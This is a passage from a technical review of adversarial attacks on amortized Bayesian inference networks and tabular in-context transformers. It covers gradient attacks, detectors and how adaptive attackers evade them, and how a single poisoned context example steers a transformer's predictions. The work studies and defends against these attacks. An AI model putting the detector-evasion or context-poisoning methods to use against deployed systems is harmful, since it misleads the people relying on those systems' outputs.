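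With β = 0.001, the worst change of length 0.1 in the irrelevant readings causes about 0.01 nats of error. The average error on clean data also falls, from 0.05 nats to about 0.008, because the bias from the penalty is smaller than the chance error it removes.

This probably explains much of what Gloeckler and colleagues saw when they varied β in the benchmarks. For a range of small β, the average log-likelihood on clean data stayed almost constant while the effect of attacks fell sharply. Beyond a certain β, clean accuracy dropped quickly and robustness improved only slowly. They suggest that in this range the exact posterior itself may not be robust to such large changes to the data, so a network can become more robust only by moving away from it. The penalty improved the networks' agreement with MCMC on attacked data but worsened it on clean data.

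Noise augmentation, a defence that takes less computation, adds random noise to the observations during training. It barely helped in the tests, as was the case with averaging ten flows. The added noise had a length of at most 1.0 on the relative scale used for the attack budgets.

The result for noise augmentation is odd, because in the linear Gaussian network adding independent noise of variance 2β to each input is mathematically equivalent to the Fisher penalty. The likely reason is that the two were applied at different strengths. Noise with a length of at most 0.25, spread over the 784 pixels of the VAE task, has a variance of at most 0.00008 per pixel. The chosen β of 0.01 corresponds to a variance of 0.02, about 250 times as much. By this calculation, the noise was at least 50 times weaker than the penalty in every task except the linear Gaussian one, where it was stronger. The equivalence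 is only approximate for flows, so it remains unclear whether much larger training noise would protect them, and how much accuracy would be lost.

### Is a posterior that is too wide the safer mistake?

All three defences tend to widen the posterior, so Delaunoy's argument that overconfidence does more harm than excess caution applies to each of them. Gloeckler and colleagues accept this argument for many applications in the natural sciences, but add that when posteriors are systematically too wide, users learn more slowly from each observation, so they have to weigh robustness against information.

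A network with wide regions can still be overconfident about a yes-or-no question. Suppose the thermometer's network is trained with β = 0.25, so that it treats the noise variance as 0.75 instead of 0.25. For a reading of 22 °C, it returns a mean of 21.1 °C and a standard deviation of 0.65 °C, where the exact values are 21.6 and 0.45. Its 90% region contains 92% of the exact posterior, so it is slightly cautious by that measure. But the penalty has also pulled the estimate toward the prior mean of 20 °C. As a result, the network gives a 9.5% chance that the room is above 22 °C, half the correct 19%, which makes it overconfident in a "no".

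The same network is harder to manipulate. An attacker must raise the reading to 23.5 °C to bring the posterior probability to 50%, compared with 22.5 °C for exact inference. Someone more worried about manipulation than about bias on ordinary data might accept this trade-off. But if the network is used to detect a danger that is rare under the prior, it will underrate that danger even when no one is attacking it.

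### Attacks that fail for the wrong reason

A defence can look strong because the attack used to test it was weak. Gloeckler and colleagues attacked an undefended SIR network by trying to increase either the KL divergence or the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). As the attack budget grew, the KL attacks did increasing damage, but the damage from the MMD attack levelled off, possibly because its gradient vanished. If they had run only the MMD attack, the network would have appeared fairly robust.

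A trained defence can also make a network look robust when it isn't, by hiding the gradient. For example, a network's posterior mean might rise in steps, staying flat over a stretch of x and then jumping by 0.5, with a posterior standard deviation of 0.1. On the flat parts the gradient is zero, so PGD has no direction to follow and the Fisher penalty is zero too. Yet a tiny change in x near the edge of a step moves the posterior mean by five standard deviations, a KL divergence of 12.5 nats. The penalty would be large if averaged over all possible inputs, because the squared slope of a step grows faster than its width shrinks. But training evaluates the penalty only at simulated observations, and in hundreds of dimensions most inputs lie between them.

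Nothing in the study suggests that its defended networks look like this, and PGD had full access to them, but the evidence against this possibility is limited. The study compares the defences using only one kind of attack, which maximises KL(q(θ|x)‖q(θ|x+δ)). This favours TRADES and the Fisher penalty over adversarial training, because they were trained to lower that same quantity. The study reports no attacks built on an undefended network and transferred to a defended one, which would not depend on the defended network's gradients. It would also be useful to test attacks on a single yes-or-no answer, where a defence that mainly widens the posterior may do little.

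### Training for the worst nearby distribution

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 change NPE's training to address other problems, such as scarce simulations, outliers or an inaccurate simulator. A limited search found no published PGD attack on any of them, so their resistance to one has to be judged from how they work.

*Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training* (Laplante, Hikida and colleagues, 2026) addresses overconfidence in networks trained on too few simulations. Its method, DRO-NPE, minimises the worst average loss over all distributions within a Wasserstein distance ρ of the simulated pairs (x, θ). This is like letting an adversary move the pairs, changing both x and θ, as long as the root-mean-square distance does not exceed ρ. The pairs share one budget, whereas in adversarial training each observation has its own. With 2,048 simulations and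 ρ = 0.14, the adversary could move every pair by 0.14 or a single pair by 6.3.

Laplante and colleagues prove that if the radius ρ is large enough, then with high probability the worst-case loss is an upper limit on the true average loss over infinitely many simulations. Up to a constant, the true loss is also an upper limit on two measures of miscalibration. The theorem concerns averages over data from the simulator, so it doesn't cover an observation that someone has altered at the time of use. The required radius also shrinks very slowly with the number of simulations n, as n^(−1/d) when x and θ together have d > 4 components. For their cosmology problem, with 39 data values and two parameters, halving the radius would take about two trillion times as many simulations. They call a computable version of the radius far too conservative in practice and choose ρ by testing on held-out simulations.

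For training they replace the worst case by an approximation, which drops a term of order ρ²:

average loss + ρ × √(average of ‖∇ log q(θ|x)‖²)

DRO-NPE takes the gradient with respect to x and θ together, at the simulated pair. If the network is exact, θ is a draw from q(θ|x), and the part of the average that comes from x is the average trace of the Fisher information. DRO-NPE therefore penalises the square root of almost the same quantity as the Fisher penalty, plus a term for sharpness in θ. It may well make networks harder to attack.

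It also takes little extra compute, since it needs no samples from the network's posterior. Training took about 1.25 times as long as ordinary NPE on a GPU and twice as long on a CPU. Choosing ρ takes longer. On a Lotka–Volterra problem with 1,024 simulations, one training run took 93 seconds, while the whole procedure, with ten rounds of search and a final run, took 1,521 seconds.

Laplante and colleagues compared DRO-NPE with ordinary NPE and two other methods that encourage wider posteriors, on four small simulators with 2 to 20 data values each. DRO-NPE was conservative on one simulator and almost perfectly calibrated on two. On Lotka–Volterra with 1,024 simulations, it remained slightly overconfident. On a cosmology problem with only 900 training simulations, ordinary NPE was severely overconfident, while DRO-NPE came closest to the stated coverage and gave the true parameters a higher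 probability than the other methods. These tests used clean data from the simulator, and they leave robustness to some shifts in the data for future work.

### Limiting the influence of outliers

In *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference*, Bharti, Dellaporta and colleagues (2026) consider a data set in which a faulty instrument has corrupted a few of many independent observations of the same θ. They train a network to approximate the likelihood, then replace Bayes' rule with a generalised posterior, which multiplies the prior by exp(−loss) for a loss other than the negative log-likelihood. Their loss compares the slopes of the log-density at each observation and gives less weight to observations far from the bulk of the data. An observation at the centre has a weight of 1, and one ten standard deviations away has a weight of about 0.01.

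They prove that a single corrupted observation can have unlimited influence on the posterior from ordinary neural likelihood estimation, but that its influence is bounded under their loss. For a faster variant, which restricts the form of the network and returns a Gaussian posterior without MCMC, they show that the KL divergence between the original and new posteriors stays bounded when one observation is replaced with any value. They describe these as the first such guarantees for amortized inference from simulators. Some earlier methods also have guarantees but must be rerun for every new data set. The Fisher penalty has no such guarantee.

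In one test, 10 of 100 observations came from a distribution shifted by −50. The 95% regions from ordinary neural likelihood estimation contained the true parameters in none of 20 runs, while those from both versions of the new method contained them in all 20. Inference took 36 seconds with the ordinary method, 163 seconds with the general version of the new method and 5 seconds with the fast version.

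An attacker limited to small changes has little reason to create outliers. Moving every observation by a tenth of a standard deviation in a well-chosen direction leaves all the weights nearly unchanged. The theorem only guarantees that the influence of one observation is finite, and that influence could still be many nats. The method also cannot compare observations when the data consist of one voltage trace. Its loss uses the first and second derivatives of the network's log-density with respect to x, which small changes to x may disturb more than the density itself. Bharti and colleagues tested fixed kinds of contamination, such as under-reported epidemics and antennas that record only noise, but did not search for the worst case.

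### Learning the error from real data

In the one-parameter example, the Fisher penalty amounts to guessing that the instrument's noise variance is 2β larger than the simulator assumes. In *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models*, O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore (2025) estimate the extra noise from real observations whose true parameters are unknown. They model the error between the simulator's output and the real data as a Gaussian whose covariance matrix is either constant or depends on θ. They train this matrix and the inference network together to maximize the probability of the real observations, then fine-tune the network on simulated data with the learned noise added.

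They prove that, given enough real data, this method picks the error model in the chosen family that comes closest to the real distribution in KL divergence. They note that this does not guarantee coverage. For example, a zero-mean Gaussian can describe a constant offset only as extra scatter. They tested the method on several kinds of mismatch, including summary statistics far outside the simulated range, signals weaker than expected and a wrong prior, and report better calibration than earlier methods.

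Learned noise has an advantage over a single β as a defence because it can differ between directions, so the network could stay sensitive where the simulator is accurate. But the learned noise describes past errors, so it doesn't reflect attacks that alter observations only after training. An attacker who can contribute to the unlabelled data could do more damage by inflating the estimated noise until the network largely ignores the measurement.

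O'Callaghan and colleagues compare their method with one that trains on a self-consistency loss. Bayes' rule says that

log p(θ) + log p(x|θ) − log p(θ|x)

equals log p(x), so it has the same value for every θ. If a network's q(θ|x) replaces the exact posterior and the result varies with θ, the network is wrong, and the loss is the variance across several values of θ. For a Gaussian posterior of the right width whose mean is off by k standard deviations, this variance is k², twice the KL divergence. No true parameter is needed, so a researcher can compute the loss on real observations.

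This loss penalizes error in the estimated posterior, while TRADES and the Fisher penalty penalize changes in the estimate when the data change. It is zero for the exact posterior, however sharply that posterior changes with the data, so in principle it doesn't force a network to underreact to evidence. A researcher could also compute the loss at x+δ, with δ found by PGD, to train the network to match the exact posterior for the altered data. That would require both the extra computation of adversarial training and a likelihood, which many simulators lack. A second network could approximate the likelihood, but an attacker might then find inputs on which the two networks make errors that are consistent with each other.

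## Can a wrong answer be caught or corrected when the question is asked?

Adversarial training and the Fisher penalty have to be applied while the network is being trained, but someone who receives a finished network can still test each answer it returns. The best test is available when the simulator's likelihood can be computed. The user can then calculate p(x|θ)p(θ), which is proportional to the unknown exact posterior, at any θ the network proposes.

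### Reweighting the network's samples

Importance sampling draws n samples θ₁ to θₙ from q(θ|x) and gives each one the weight

w_i = p(x|θ_i) p(θ_i) / q(θ_i|x)

If the network is exact, every weight equals the evidence p(x). If the network gives some value of θ too little probability, samples there are too rare and their weights are correspondingly large, so the weighted samples represent the exact posterior. Uneven weights waste samples, and the effective number that remains is

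n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

The sample efficiency, n_eff/n, is 1 when all the weights are equal and 1/n when a single sample has all the weight.

Suppose the thermometer shows 22 °C, so the exact posterior has mean 21.6 and standard deviation 0.45. An attacker has made the network return a mean of 20.7 with the same standard deviation. Five invented samples from the network get these weights:

| Sample θ (°C) | Likelihood × prior | Network's density q | Weight |
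|---|---|---|---|
| 20.1 | 0.0002 | 0.36 | 0.0006 |
| 20.4 | 0.0018 | 0.71 | 0.0025 |
| 20.7 | 0.0085 | 0.89 | 0.0095 |
| 21.0 | 0.026 | 0.71 | 0.037 |
| 21.3 | 0.051 | 0.36 | 0.141 |

The weights add up to 0.191 and their squares to 0.0215, so the effective sample size (n_eff) is 1.7 and the efficiency is 34%. The warmest sample has 74% of the total weight. The weighted mean is 21.2 °C, more than halfway from the network's answer to the correct one.

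An efficiency of 34% is far too flattering. With many samples it would settle at 1.7%, because the samples that matter most, near 21.6 °C and above, are rare under the network and did not turn up among the first five. When the network's Gaussian has the right width but is off by k standard deviations, the long-run efficiency is exp(−k²):

| Error in the mean, in standard deviations | Long-run efficiency | Samples needed for 100 effective ones |
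|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 270 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 5,500 |
| 3 | 0.012% | 810,000 |
| 5 | 0.0000000014% | 7 trillion |

According to *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020), reweighting in general needs many more samples than ρ, the average of (p/q)² over the network's distribution q, where p is the true posterior. The long-run efficiency is 1/ρ. Reweighting can therefore repair a moderate error. A large error leaves too few useful samples for a repair, but the user can see that the efficiency is low and run MCMC instead.

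Small errors, by contrast, are hard to detect from the efficiency, but weighting the samples corrects them. If the attacker moves the network's mean only from 21.6 to 22.0 °C, the network's answer to "is the room above 22 °C?" rises from 19% to 50%. The efficiency is still 45%, which would not look alarming. A user who reports the weighted samples still gets 19%, but one who only checks the efficiency and then reports the network's own answer gets 50%.

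Importance sampling also corrects posteriors that are too wide more easily than ones that are too narrow. If a Gaussian posterior is twice as wide as the true one, the efficiency is 66%. If it is half as wide, the efficiency falls toward zero as the number of samples grows, because rare samples in the tails get enormous weights. This makes it easy to correct networks that training-time defences have made too cautious, but hard to correct the overconfident posteriors that attacks produce.

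### The gravitational-wave test

In *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*, Dax, Green and colleagues (2022) applied this check to DINGO, an NPE network that infers 15 parameters of a pair of merging black holes from the signal in two detectors. They also attacked the network.

Dax and colleagues first tried to shift or truncate the network's posterior with minimal changes to the data, but the output barely moved unless the data changed significantly. They give two reasons. The first is that the training data are very noisy, which regularizes the network. The second is that the network's first layer starts from the principal components of clean gravitational-wave signals, the patterns that account for most of the differences between them, so it mostly removes any part of a perturbation that doesn't look like such a signal. The second reason is plausible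 because many of the attacks on other simulators seem to work through directions that carry no information about the parameters. They report no experiment that separates the two effects.

The next attack did not require the change to be small. It started from random Gaussian noise and altered it until the network returned the same posterior as for the real event GW150914. At each of 400 steps, the attack raised the average log q(θ|x) of parameter values drawn from the network's posterior for the real event, which lowers the KL divergence between the two posteriors. The usual version of DINGO refines its samples over many iterations and has no usable gradient, so the attack used a version trained with standard NPE.

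The attack succeeded. The two posteriors were almost identical, although the attacked data looked visibly different from the real recording. Importance sampling gave very different results for the two:

| Data | Sample efficiency | Effective samples per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Real GW150914 data | 1.48% | 1,480 |
| Attacked data | 0.006% | 6 |

The attack reduced the efficiency of the network it targeted about 250-fold, a drop large enough to detect clearly. The iterative version of DINGO reaches 28.8% on the real data, but that figure is not the baseline for this drop because the attack used a different network.

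It was also an easy case, because the attacker could make changes of any size and didn't try to pass the check. A low efficiency also doesn't necessarily mean there was an attack. In the same study, a stretch of data with no signal and a burst of detector noise had efficiencies of about 0.001%. Of 42 real events, two had efficiencies of 0.1% or less with at least one of the two signal models, though one of those events may be a noise fluctuation. The efficiency reflects errors in all 15 parameters together, so the distribution of any single parameter can still be accurate when the efficiency is low.

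Reweighting is slow because it requires evaluating the likelihood. DINGO returns samples in under a minute, but reweighting 100,000 of them takes up to an hour on 64 processor cores with the faster signal model and about ten hours with the slower one. That is still much quicker than conventional sampling, which would take months per event with the slower model. Many simulators in biology, including the crab's nerve circuit, have no likelihood formula to evaluate.

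### What a high efficiency can hide

The weights only cover values that the network samples. Suppose a ball thrown at an unknown angle lands 13 metres away, and the exact posterior gives a low throw and a high throw 50% each. An attacked network returns only the peak for the low throw, with the correct shape. The exact density is then half the network's at every sample, so all the weights are equal and the efficiency is 100%. Reweighting can't recover the high throw, because the network gives it a probability of zero.

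*Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (2026) measures this failure. On a target with eight peaks in 16 dimensions, a sampler that matched one peak exactly had an efficiency of 98% to nearly 100% while missing 87% of the probability. Normalizing flows that had learned two of the eight peaks had efficiencies of 91% to 97% and missed 78% to 87%. Those flows were trained with KL(q‖p), which can stay small when the network misses peaks. NPE uses KL(p‖q), which becomes very large when the network gives almost no probability to a region where the exact posterior has some. Dax and colleagues rely on this property to argue that DINGO covers the whole posterior.

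However, the property comes from a loss averaged over simulated observations, and an attacker may submit an observation that the simulator would never produce. Dax and colleagues found real events for which the network had strongly undersampled parts of the posterior. They recommend plotting the evidence estimate, which is the average weight, against the number of samples. If the estimate jumps whenever a rare sample with a very large weight arrives, the network has missed part of the posterior.

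The plot only helps if such a sample is drawn. If the attacked network gives the high throw a probability of one in 100,000, a user who draws 10,000 samples has a 90% chance of seeing none of them, in which case the efficiency is 100%. With one such sample, the efficiency drops to about 0.01%. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) proves more generally that if a test declares convergence when the estimated variance is small, it will probably do so by a sample size that depends only on the chosen tolerance, whatever the two distributions are.

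The problem can also occur when the posterior has one peak. If the thermometer's network returned the exact posterior restricted to temperatures above 22 °C, the weights would again be equal and the efficiency 100%. The network would give a 100% probability that the room is above 22 °C, when the correct probability is 19%. Equal weights show only that q has the right shape where it puts its samples.

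Drawing some of the samples from the prior is a countermeasure that takes little compute. If one sample in ten comes from the prior and the mixture replaces q in the weight formula, about one sample in 70 falls between 21 and 22 °C and has 70 to 540 times the weight of a sample above 22 °C. The efficiency drops sharply and the weighted answer moves back toward 19%. This works for one unknown, but with 15 unknowns and a narrow posterior, samples from the prior almost never land where the likelihood is high.

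### Checking only the suspicious observations

Because likelihoods take time, users may want to reserve them for doubtful cases. Li, Vehtari and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Bayesian Workflow*, put three checks in order of cost:

1. Compress the observation to a short summary and measure how far it lies from the summaries of the training simulations, allowing for their spread and correlations. Accept the network's samples unless the distance is among the largest 5%.
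2. Reweight the rejected cases with a form of importance sampling that smooths the largest weights. Accept the result unless these weights have too heavy a tail.
3. Run many short MCMC chains on whatever is left, starting from the network's samples.

Of 15,000 records from a psychology experiment, 13,498 passed the distance check. Reweighting resolved 827 more and MCMC resolved another 554, leaving 121 unresolved. The whole procedure took 11 hours, compared with an estimated 193 hours for MCMC on every record.

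This order works well for ordinary data but is wrong against an attacker. Most observations pass the distance check and never reach the likelihood, and the distance may come from a summary that the network itself has learned. In the earlier example with 1,000 irrelevant readings, the worst change of length 0.1 moved the network's answer by 3.2 posterior standard deviations. If the summary is the network's estimate of θ, that shift is only a third of the summary's spread across simulations, so the check would flag about 6% of attacked observations and 5% of clean ones. Importance sampling, which uses the likelihood, would have a long-run efficiency of 0.004% on the attacked observations.

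Li and colleagues did not test attacks, but they found that some data sets with small distances still had poor posteriors. They advise sending every observation through the reweighting step when the stakes are high. In their four problems, that step took between 0.06 and 3 seconds per accepted data set, so this safer approach adds little time for simulators of this kind.

### Checks without a likelihood

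When there is no likelihood, the user can still use a posterior predictive check, which compares the observation with data simulated from the network's answer. This check exposed the attack on the voltage trace.

The check can be much weaker when the data are sparse. For the thermometer with the attacked mean of 20.7 °C, simulated readings have that same mean and a standard deviation of 0.67 °C. The actual reading of 22 °C is 1.9 standard deviations away, and about 5% of simulated readings would be at least as far from the mean. The check therefore barely flags the attack, although the network now gives a 0.2% chance, instead of 19%, that the room is above 22 °C.

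A posterior predictive check is weaker still against an attack that moves the mean up to 22.0 °C. The simulated readings then centre exactly on the observed one and fit it better than those from the exact posterior, whose mean the prior pulls down to 21.6 °C. The check compares the answer with the data alone, so it can't detect that a network has neglected the prior. It also misses the absence of the high throw, because every simulated low throw lands close to 13 metres.

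The minimum-distance summaries of Khoo and colleagues correct the network's input instead of judging its output. They apply when the data consist of many independent observations of the same θ. An ordinary NPE network receives such data as a summary, such as the mean. If 20 of 100 readings are wrong by 8 units in the same direction and ordinary noise has a standard deviation of 1 unit, the mean moves by 1.6 units, or about 16 posterior standard deviations.

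During preparation, Khoo and colleagues train a second network to predict the distribution of individual observations from any summary. When a data set arrives, the method checks how well its original summary matches the data. If the match is worse than a threshold set on clean simulations, the method searches for the summary whose predicted distribution best matches the observations and gives that summary to the unchanged inference network. It measures the match by maximum mean discrepancy with a bounded similarity function, so an extreme observation counts no more than a moderately odd one. In the example, the best match is the summary that describes the 80 good readings.

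The method improved accuracy in most of the paper's tests, including one in which pure noise replaced some of the microscope images of a protein. The paper's theorem guarantees only that the posterior changes at a finite rate as contamination rises from zero, and the method degraded when a large share of the data was bad. It also left moderately shifted outliers uncorrected because they did not reach the threshold.

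An attacker would target that gap. All of the tests used fixed kinds of contamination, and none searched for the worst one. The method might help against small, targeted changes because it matches the observations themselves, so it could correct a learned summary that an attack had distorted. But the search starts from the attacked summary and could stop at a poor match nearby. The method also can't be used on a single voltage trace, which doesn't provide a large set of good observations to outweigh the bad ones.

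### Why reported uncertainty is a poor alarm

The attacked NPE networks became confident in wrong values, so a user can't rely on a wide posterior to warn of a strange input. Bayesian neural networks might give a better warning because they also represent uncertainty about the network's weights.

An inference network has one fixed set of weights, and q(θ|x) describes uncertainty about the unknown quantity θ behind an observation x. A Bayesian neural network instead keeps a probability distribution over its weights, given the training data, and predicts by averaging the outputs of many sampled sets of weights. These outputs should be similar where training data are plentiful and differ far from the data. Their spread measures how weakly the training data determine the prediction, which q(θ|x) does not measure. If adversarial inputs lie away from the training data, this spread might reveal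 them.

Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, tested this idea on image classifiers. They approximated the distribution over weights in four ways, including Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the reference standard. A 40-step PGD attack reduced the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network's accuracy on handwritten digits from 99.3% to 0.6%. An ordinary network with fixed weights had 1.1% accuracy under attack.

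They then mixed clean and attacked images in equal numbers and had the classifier reject the images it was least certain about. Its score was its accuracy on the remaining images, averaged over every rejection rate from 0% to 99%. A perfect detector would score 87.5%, random rejection 50%, and a detector that rejects all the clean images first 12.5%. The attack in the first column was designed only to cause errors. The other columns use a two-stage version, with 40 steps to cause errors and 40 more to reduce the uncertainty.

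| Distribution over weights | Digits, errors only | Digits, two-stage | Clothing, two-stage | Colour photographs, two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 63% | 60% | 41% | not tested |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 25% | 27% | 29% | 20% |
| Variational, over weights | 35% | 20% | 25% | 20% |
| Variational, over functions | 39% | 18% | 24% | 20% |

In most cases the classifier was more certain about attacked images than about clean ones, even when the attacker had ignored uncertainty, so uncertainty was worse than useless for detecting attacks. The exception was Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on digits, which scored 60%. That is better than chance but far from a reliable detector, and the advantage disappeared on pictures of clothing.

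Several earlier studies had reported that Bayesian networks resist attack. Feng and colleagues examined the code of four and traced the favourable results to faulty attacks. One study had reported 97% accuracy under PGD, which fell to 2% once they fixed the errors. The code had twice applied the function that turns scores into probabilities, and numerical overflow had set many gradients to zero, so the attack often had no gradient to follow.

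These experiments concern class labels, not posteriors over continuous parameters, but there is little reason to expect the width of an NPE network's posterior to be harder for an attacker to control. The same network outputs both the mean and the width, and an attacker can include the width in the objective. Gloeckler and colleagues tested an ensemble of ten flows, which is a crude version of averaging over weights, and found it about as easy to attack as a single flow.

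### Attackers who know about the check

Feng and colleagues report that in 2017 Carlini and Wagner broke most existing detectors of adversarial images, largely by designing attacks for each detector. They also cite Tramèr's result that a strong detector could be turned into a strong classifier, though only by an impractically slow procedure. A claim to detect attacks reliably therefore deserves as much suspicion as a claim to withstand them.

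An adaptive attacker adds the detector's score to the objective and uses PGD to look for a perturbation that produces both the wrong answer and a low score. This requires a score with a useful gradient, or enough queries to estimate one. Distances between summaries, predictive uncertainty, and the threshold that triggers minimum-distance summaries all meet this condition. Posterior predictive checks are harder to attack if the simulator has no gradient, but the attacker can plan around them by running the simulator, finding parameters that produce similar data but a different answer, and using the network's posterior at that point as the target.

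An attacker trying to keep the importance-sampling efficiency high can calculate it as easily as the user can. The user still has some protection because the likelihood and the prior are formulas, and no change to x makes the computer evaluate them wrongly. A network's answer therefore gets nearly equal weights across all possible samples only if it is close to the exact posterior for x+δ or to some part of it. The attacker can still hide part of the posterior or move the exact posterior itself. The test on DINGO included no attack that tried to keep the efficiency high, so it is unknown how easily a real network can be made to miss the part an attacker wants hidden. The protection disappears if a trained network replaces the likelihood formula, as in neural likelihood estimation.

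MCMC has the same strength, as in the correction of VAE encoders, and a related weakness. Li and colleagues start their chains from the network's samples, and these chains converged faster than randomly started ones in two of their four problems. But if an attack has hidden the high throw, every chain starts at the low one and may stay there. The usual diagnostic compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, so it can't detect that all the chains are stuck in the same place. Using the network's samples as proposed moves doesn't solve this. *Convergence of Independence Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms in High Dimensions* (2026) proves that, for samplers that draw each proposal independently of the current state, this diagnostic has a nontrivial probability of approving an inaccurate run. Starting some chains from the prior, as Gloeckler and colleagues did for their reference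 posteriors, takes longer but prevents the attacker from controlling every starting point.

An attacker who can't get a wrong answer accepted can still make correct answers slower to compute. Any change that lowers the efficiency sends an observation to MCMC, which took 57 seconds per accepted record in the psychology experiment, compared with a small fraction of a second for the network. If most of the 15,000 records needed MCMC, the analysis would take about as long as it would without a trained network.

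## Are transformers that infer from a whole data set in their context vulnerable too?

An NPE network takes a single observation as input. A prior-fitted network is a transformer that takes a table of labelled examples, called the context, and one unlabelled query row, and returns a probability for each label the row might have. An attacker can therefore change either the query row or the context. Researchers have made both kinds of attack work.

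### Bayesian prediction from a table

Call the table D, the query row x and its unknown label y. A Bayesian considers many hypotheses φ about the process that produced the table, such as a causal model in which income and debt determine who repays a loan. The prediction averages over these hypotheses:

p(y|x, D) = the average of p(y|x, φ) over φ drawn from p(φ|D)

This is the posterior predictive distribution, and the exact average is usually impossible to compute. *TabPFN* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2022) trained a transformer to approximate it. Its training data came from random causal models and random neural networks drawn from a prior, each of which generated a synthetic table. Some labels in each table were hidden, and training minimised the average of −log q(y|x, D) on them. This is the NPE loss, with the label as the unknown and the pair (x, D) as the observation. Training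 took 20 hours on eight graphics processors and used about nine million tables. The trained network predicts the labels for a new table in one pass, without changing its weights.

As with NPE, the training loss is an average, so it does little to limit errors on inputs that the synthetic prior rarely produces. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) point out in *When to Trust a PFN* that these priors draw the context and query rows independently from the same process. The network therefore never trains on tables in which someone has planted a row or altered the query.

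### Changing the query row

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on two such networks, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, using data on loan applications, possible phishing web addresses, and intensive-care patients. The attacker had the weights and the context but could change only the query row, within a distance of 0.5. Altered rows also had to obey the data's rules; for example, a salary can't be negative. The attack ran ten steps of a PGD variant that repairs rows that break these rules, then a slower evolutionary search.

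Robust accuracy here means the share of rows from the positive class that the network still labels correctly. On the credit data it fell from 59.7% to 9.0% for TabPFNv2 (the paper's introduction gives 8.5%) and from 59.6% to 10.2% for TabICL. The most robust specialised model, a neural network called STG trained on the credit data, fell only from 66.0% to 52.6%. XGBoost, a widely used decision-tree method, fell to 10.3%, so the weakness isn't limited to networks that learn from their context.

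These figures do not distinguish network errors from correct responses to a changed row. The credit labels are hard to predict, so many applications must have probabilities near 50%, and a small change in an applicant's finances could legitimately change the predicted label. But STG was about as accurate on clean data, and its predictions were much harder to change. Evidently a model can reach that accuracy without being so sensitive, which suggests network error in TabPFNv2 and TabICL, although STG could instead be underreacting to real changes.

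An attacker does not need the network's weights. Djilani and colleagues built rows to attack VIME, another specialised network, and these reduced TabPFNv2's accuracy on the credit data to 9.9%, almost as low as the direct attack did. Knowing the context can matter more than knowing the weights. Robust accuracy was 9.2% when the attacker used a copy of TabPFNv2 with the same context, 33% when the copy had a different context drawn from the same source, and 46% when it had only a tenth of the real context. Knowing the context mattered much less on the intensive-care data, where the corresponding figures were 31%, 35% and 37%.

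Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, attacked TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL using only their output probabilities. They trained a small network to imitate those outputs, ran PGD on the imitation, and gave the altered rows to the real model. On one of two sets of network-traffic records, with each standardised column allowed to move by up to 0.2, this changed TabPFN-2.5's correct answers 38 percentage points more often than random noise of the same size. For TabICL the advantage was 35 points with a limit of 0.05 but less than one point with a limit of 0.5, where random noise was almost as effective. The altered rows might not correspond to traffic that anyone could send.

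### Defending with the context instead of the weights

Djilani and colleagues prepared two defences using attacks of size 0.3 and tested them against attacks of size 0.5. One of them, adversarial fine-tuning, splits the context into evidence rows and query rows, attacks the query rows, and updates the network's weights to label them correctly. The roles rotate so that every row is attacked.

Adversarial in-context learning runs the same attacks but does not change the weights. It replaces each original row in the context with its altered version, keeping the correct label, so the next round of attacks runs on a context that already contains altered rows. Each attack starts from the clean version of the row, so the changes don't build up over the rounds.

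The table gives robust accuracy against the full attack, when the defences were also prepared with the full attack.

| Data | Network | No attack, no defence | No defence | Fine-tuned weights | Adversarial context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | TabPFNv2 | 59.7% | 9.0% | 12.0% | 41.2% |
| Credit | TabICL | 59.6% | 10.2% | 20.4% | 39.6% |
| Phishing | TabPFNv2 | 97.1% | 25.2% | 31.2% | 69.4% |
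| Phishing | TabICL | 96.7% | 20.2% | 22.6% | 75.6% |
| Intensive care | TabPFNv2 | 70.7% | 30.8% | 31.1% | 51.5% |
| Intensive care | TabICL | 75.5% | 30.5% | 32.2% | 54.7% |

Changing the context worked far better than changing the weights, and it cost little on clean data. The largest drop in overall accuracy was about two points, for TabICL on the intensive-care records. (The paper's introduction puts the improvement for TabPFNv2 on credit at 9.9% to 41.2%, but its tables start from 9.0%.)

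How well the defence works depends on the attack used to prepare it. When Djilani and colleagues prepared the credit context with only the PGD variant, TabPFNv2 kept 42.0% against that variant but 14.7% against the full attack. The best specialised model with adversarial training reached 69.9% on credit, higher than either defended network.

From a Bayesian point of view, each altered row in the adversarial context is extra evidence that a borrower with slightly different finances has the same label. Exact inference from such a table would also become less sensitive to small changes. The network still infers in the same way. The user has to run the attacks again for every new table, which loses some of the advantage of a network that needs no training on the task.

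### Changing one example

Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, studied attacks on the evidence in a setting simple enough for a proof. Each example has 20 random features x_i and a label y_i = w·x_i, with a new hidden w for every task. The network sees 40 examples and predicts the label of a query. A transformer with one layer of linear attention learns to make a single step of gradient descent on the examples, and in this setting the best such step is

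prediction = (1/61) Σ_i y_i (x_i · x_query)

The prediction is a weighted sum of the labels, so an attacker who controls one label can calculate the value that produces any prediction they want. Anwar and colleagues prove that replacing any one example is enough. The attacker can use ordinary features and calculate the label, or choose a label and calculate the features.

The theorem allows replacements that look abnormal. In this setting, labels and x_i·x_query both have a standard deviation of about 4.5. To move the prediction by 4.5, the attacker would typically have to change one label by 61, which a simple outlier check would catch.

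Larger transformers, with eight layers and the architecture of the language model GPT-2, were also easy to steer. An attacker using gradients could bring the prediction close to a chosen target by altering the features of one example, but an attacker who altered only labels usually had to change several. Adding layers did not consistently make the models more robust. A longer context did when the attacker could alter a fixed number of examples, but not when the attacker could alter a fixed share of them.

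Anwar and colleagues also tried each attack on other networks trained the same way from different random initializations. Attacks transferred well between networks with three or six layers but poorly between larger ones. This is some evidence that attacks built on a substitute network may not work well against a large one. The experiments on NPE left that question open.

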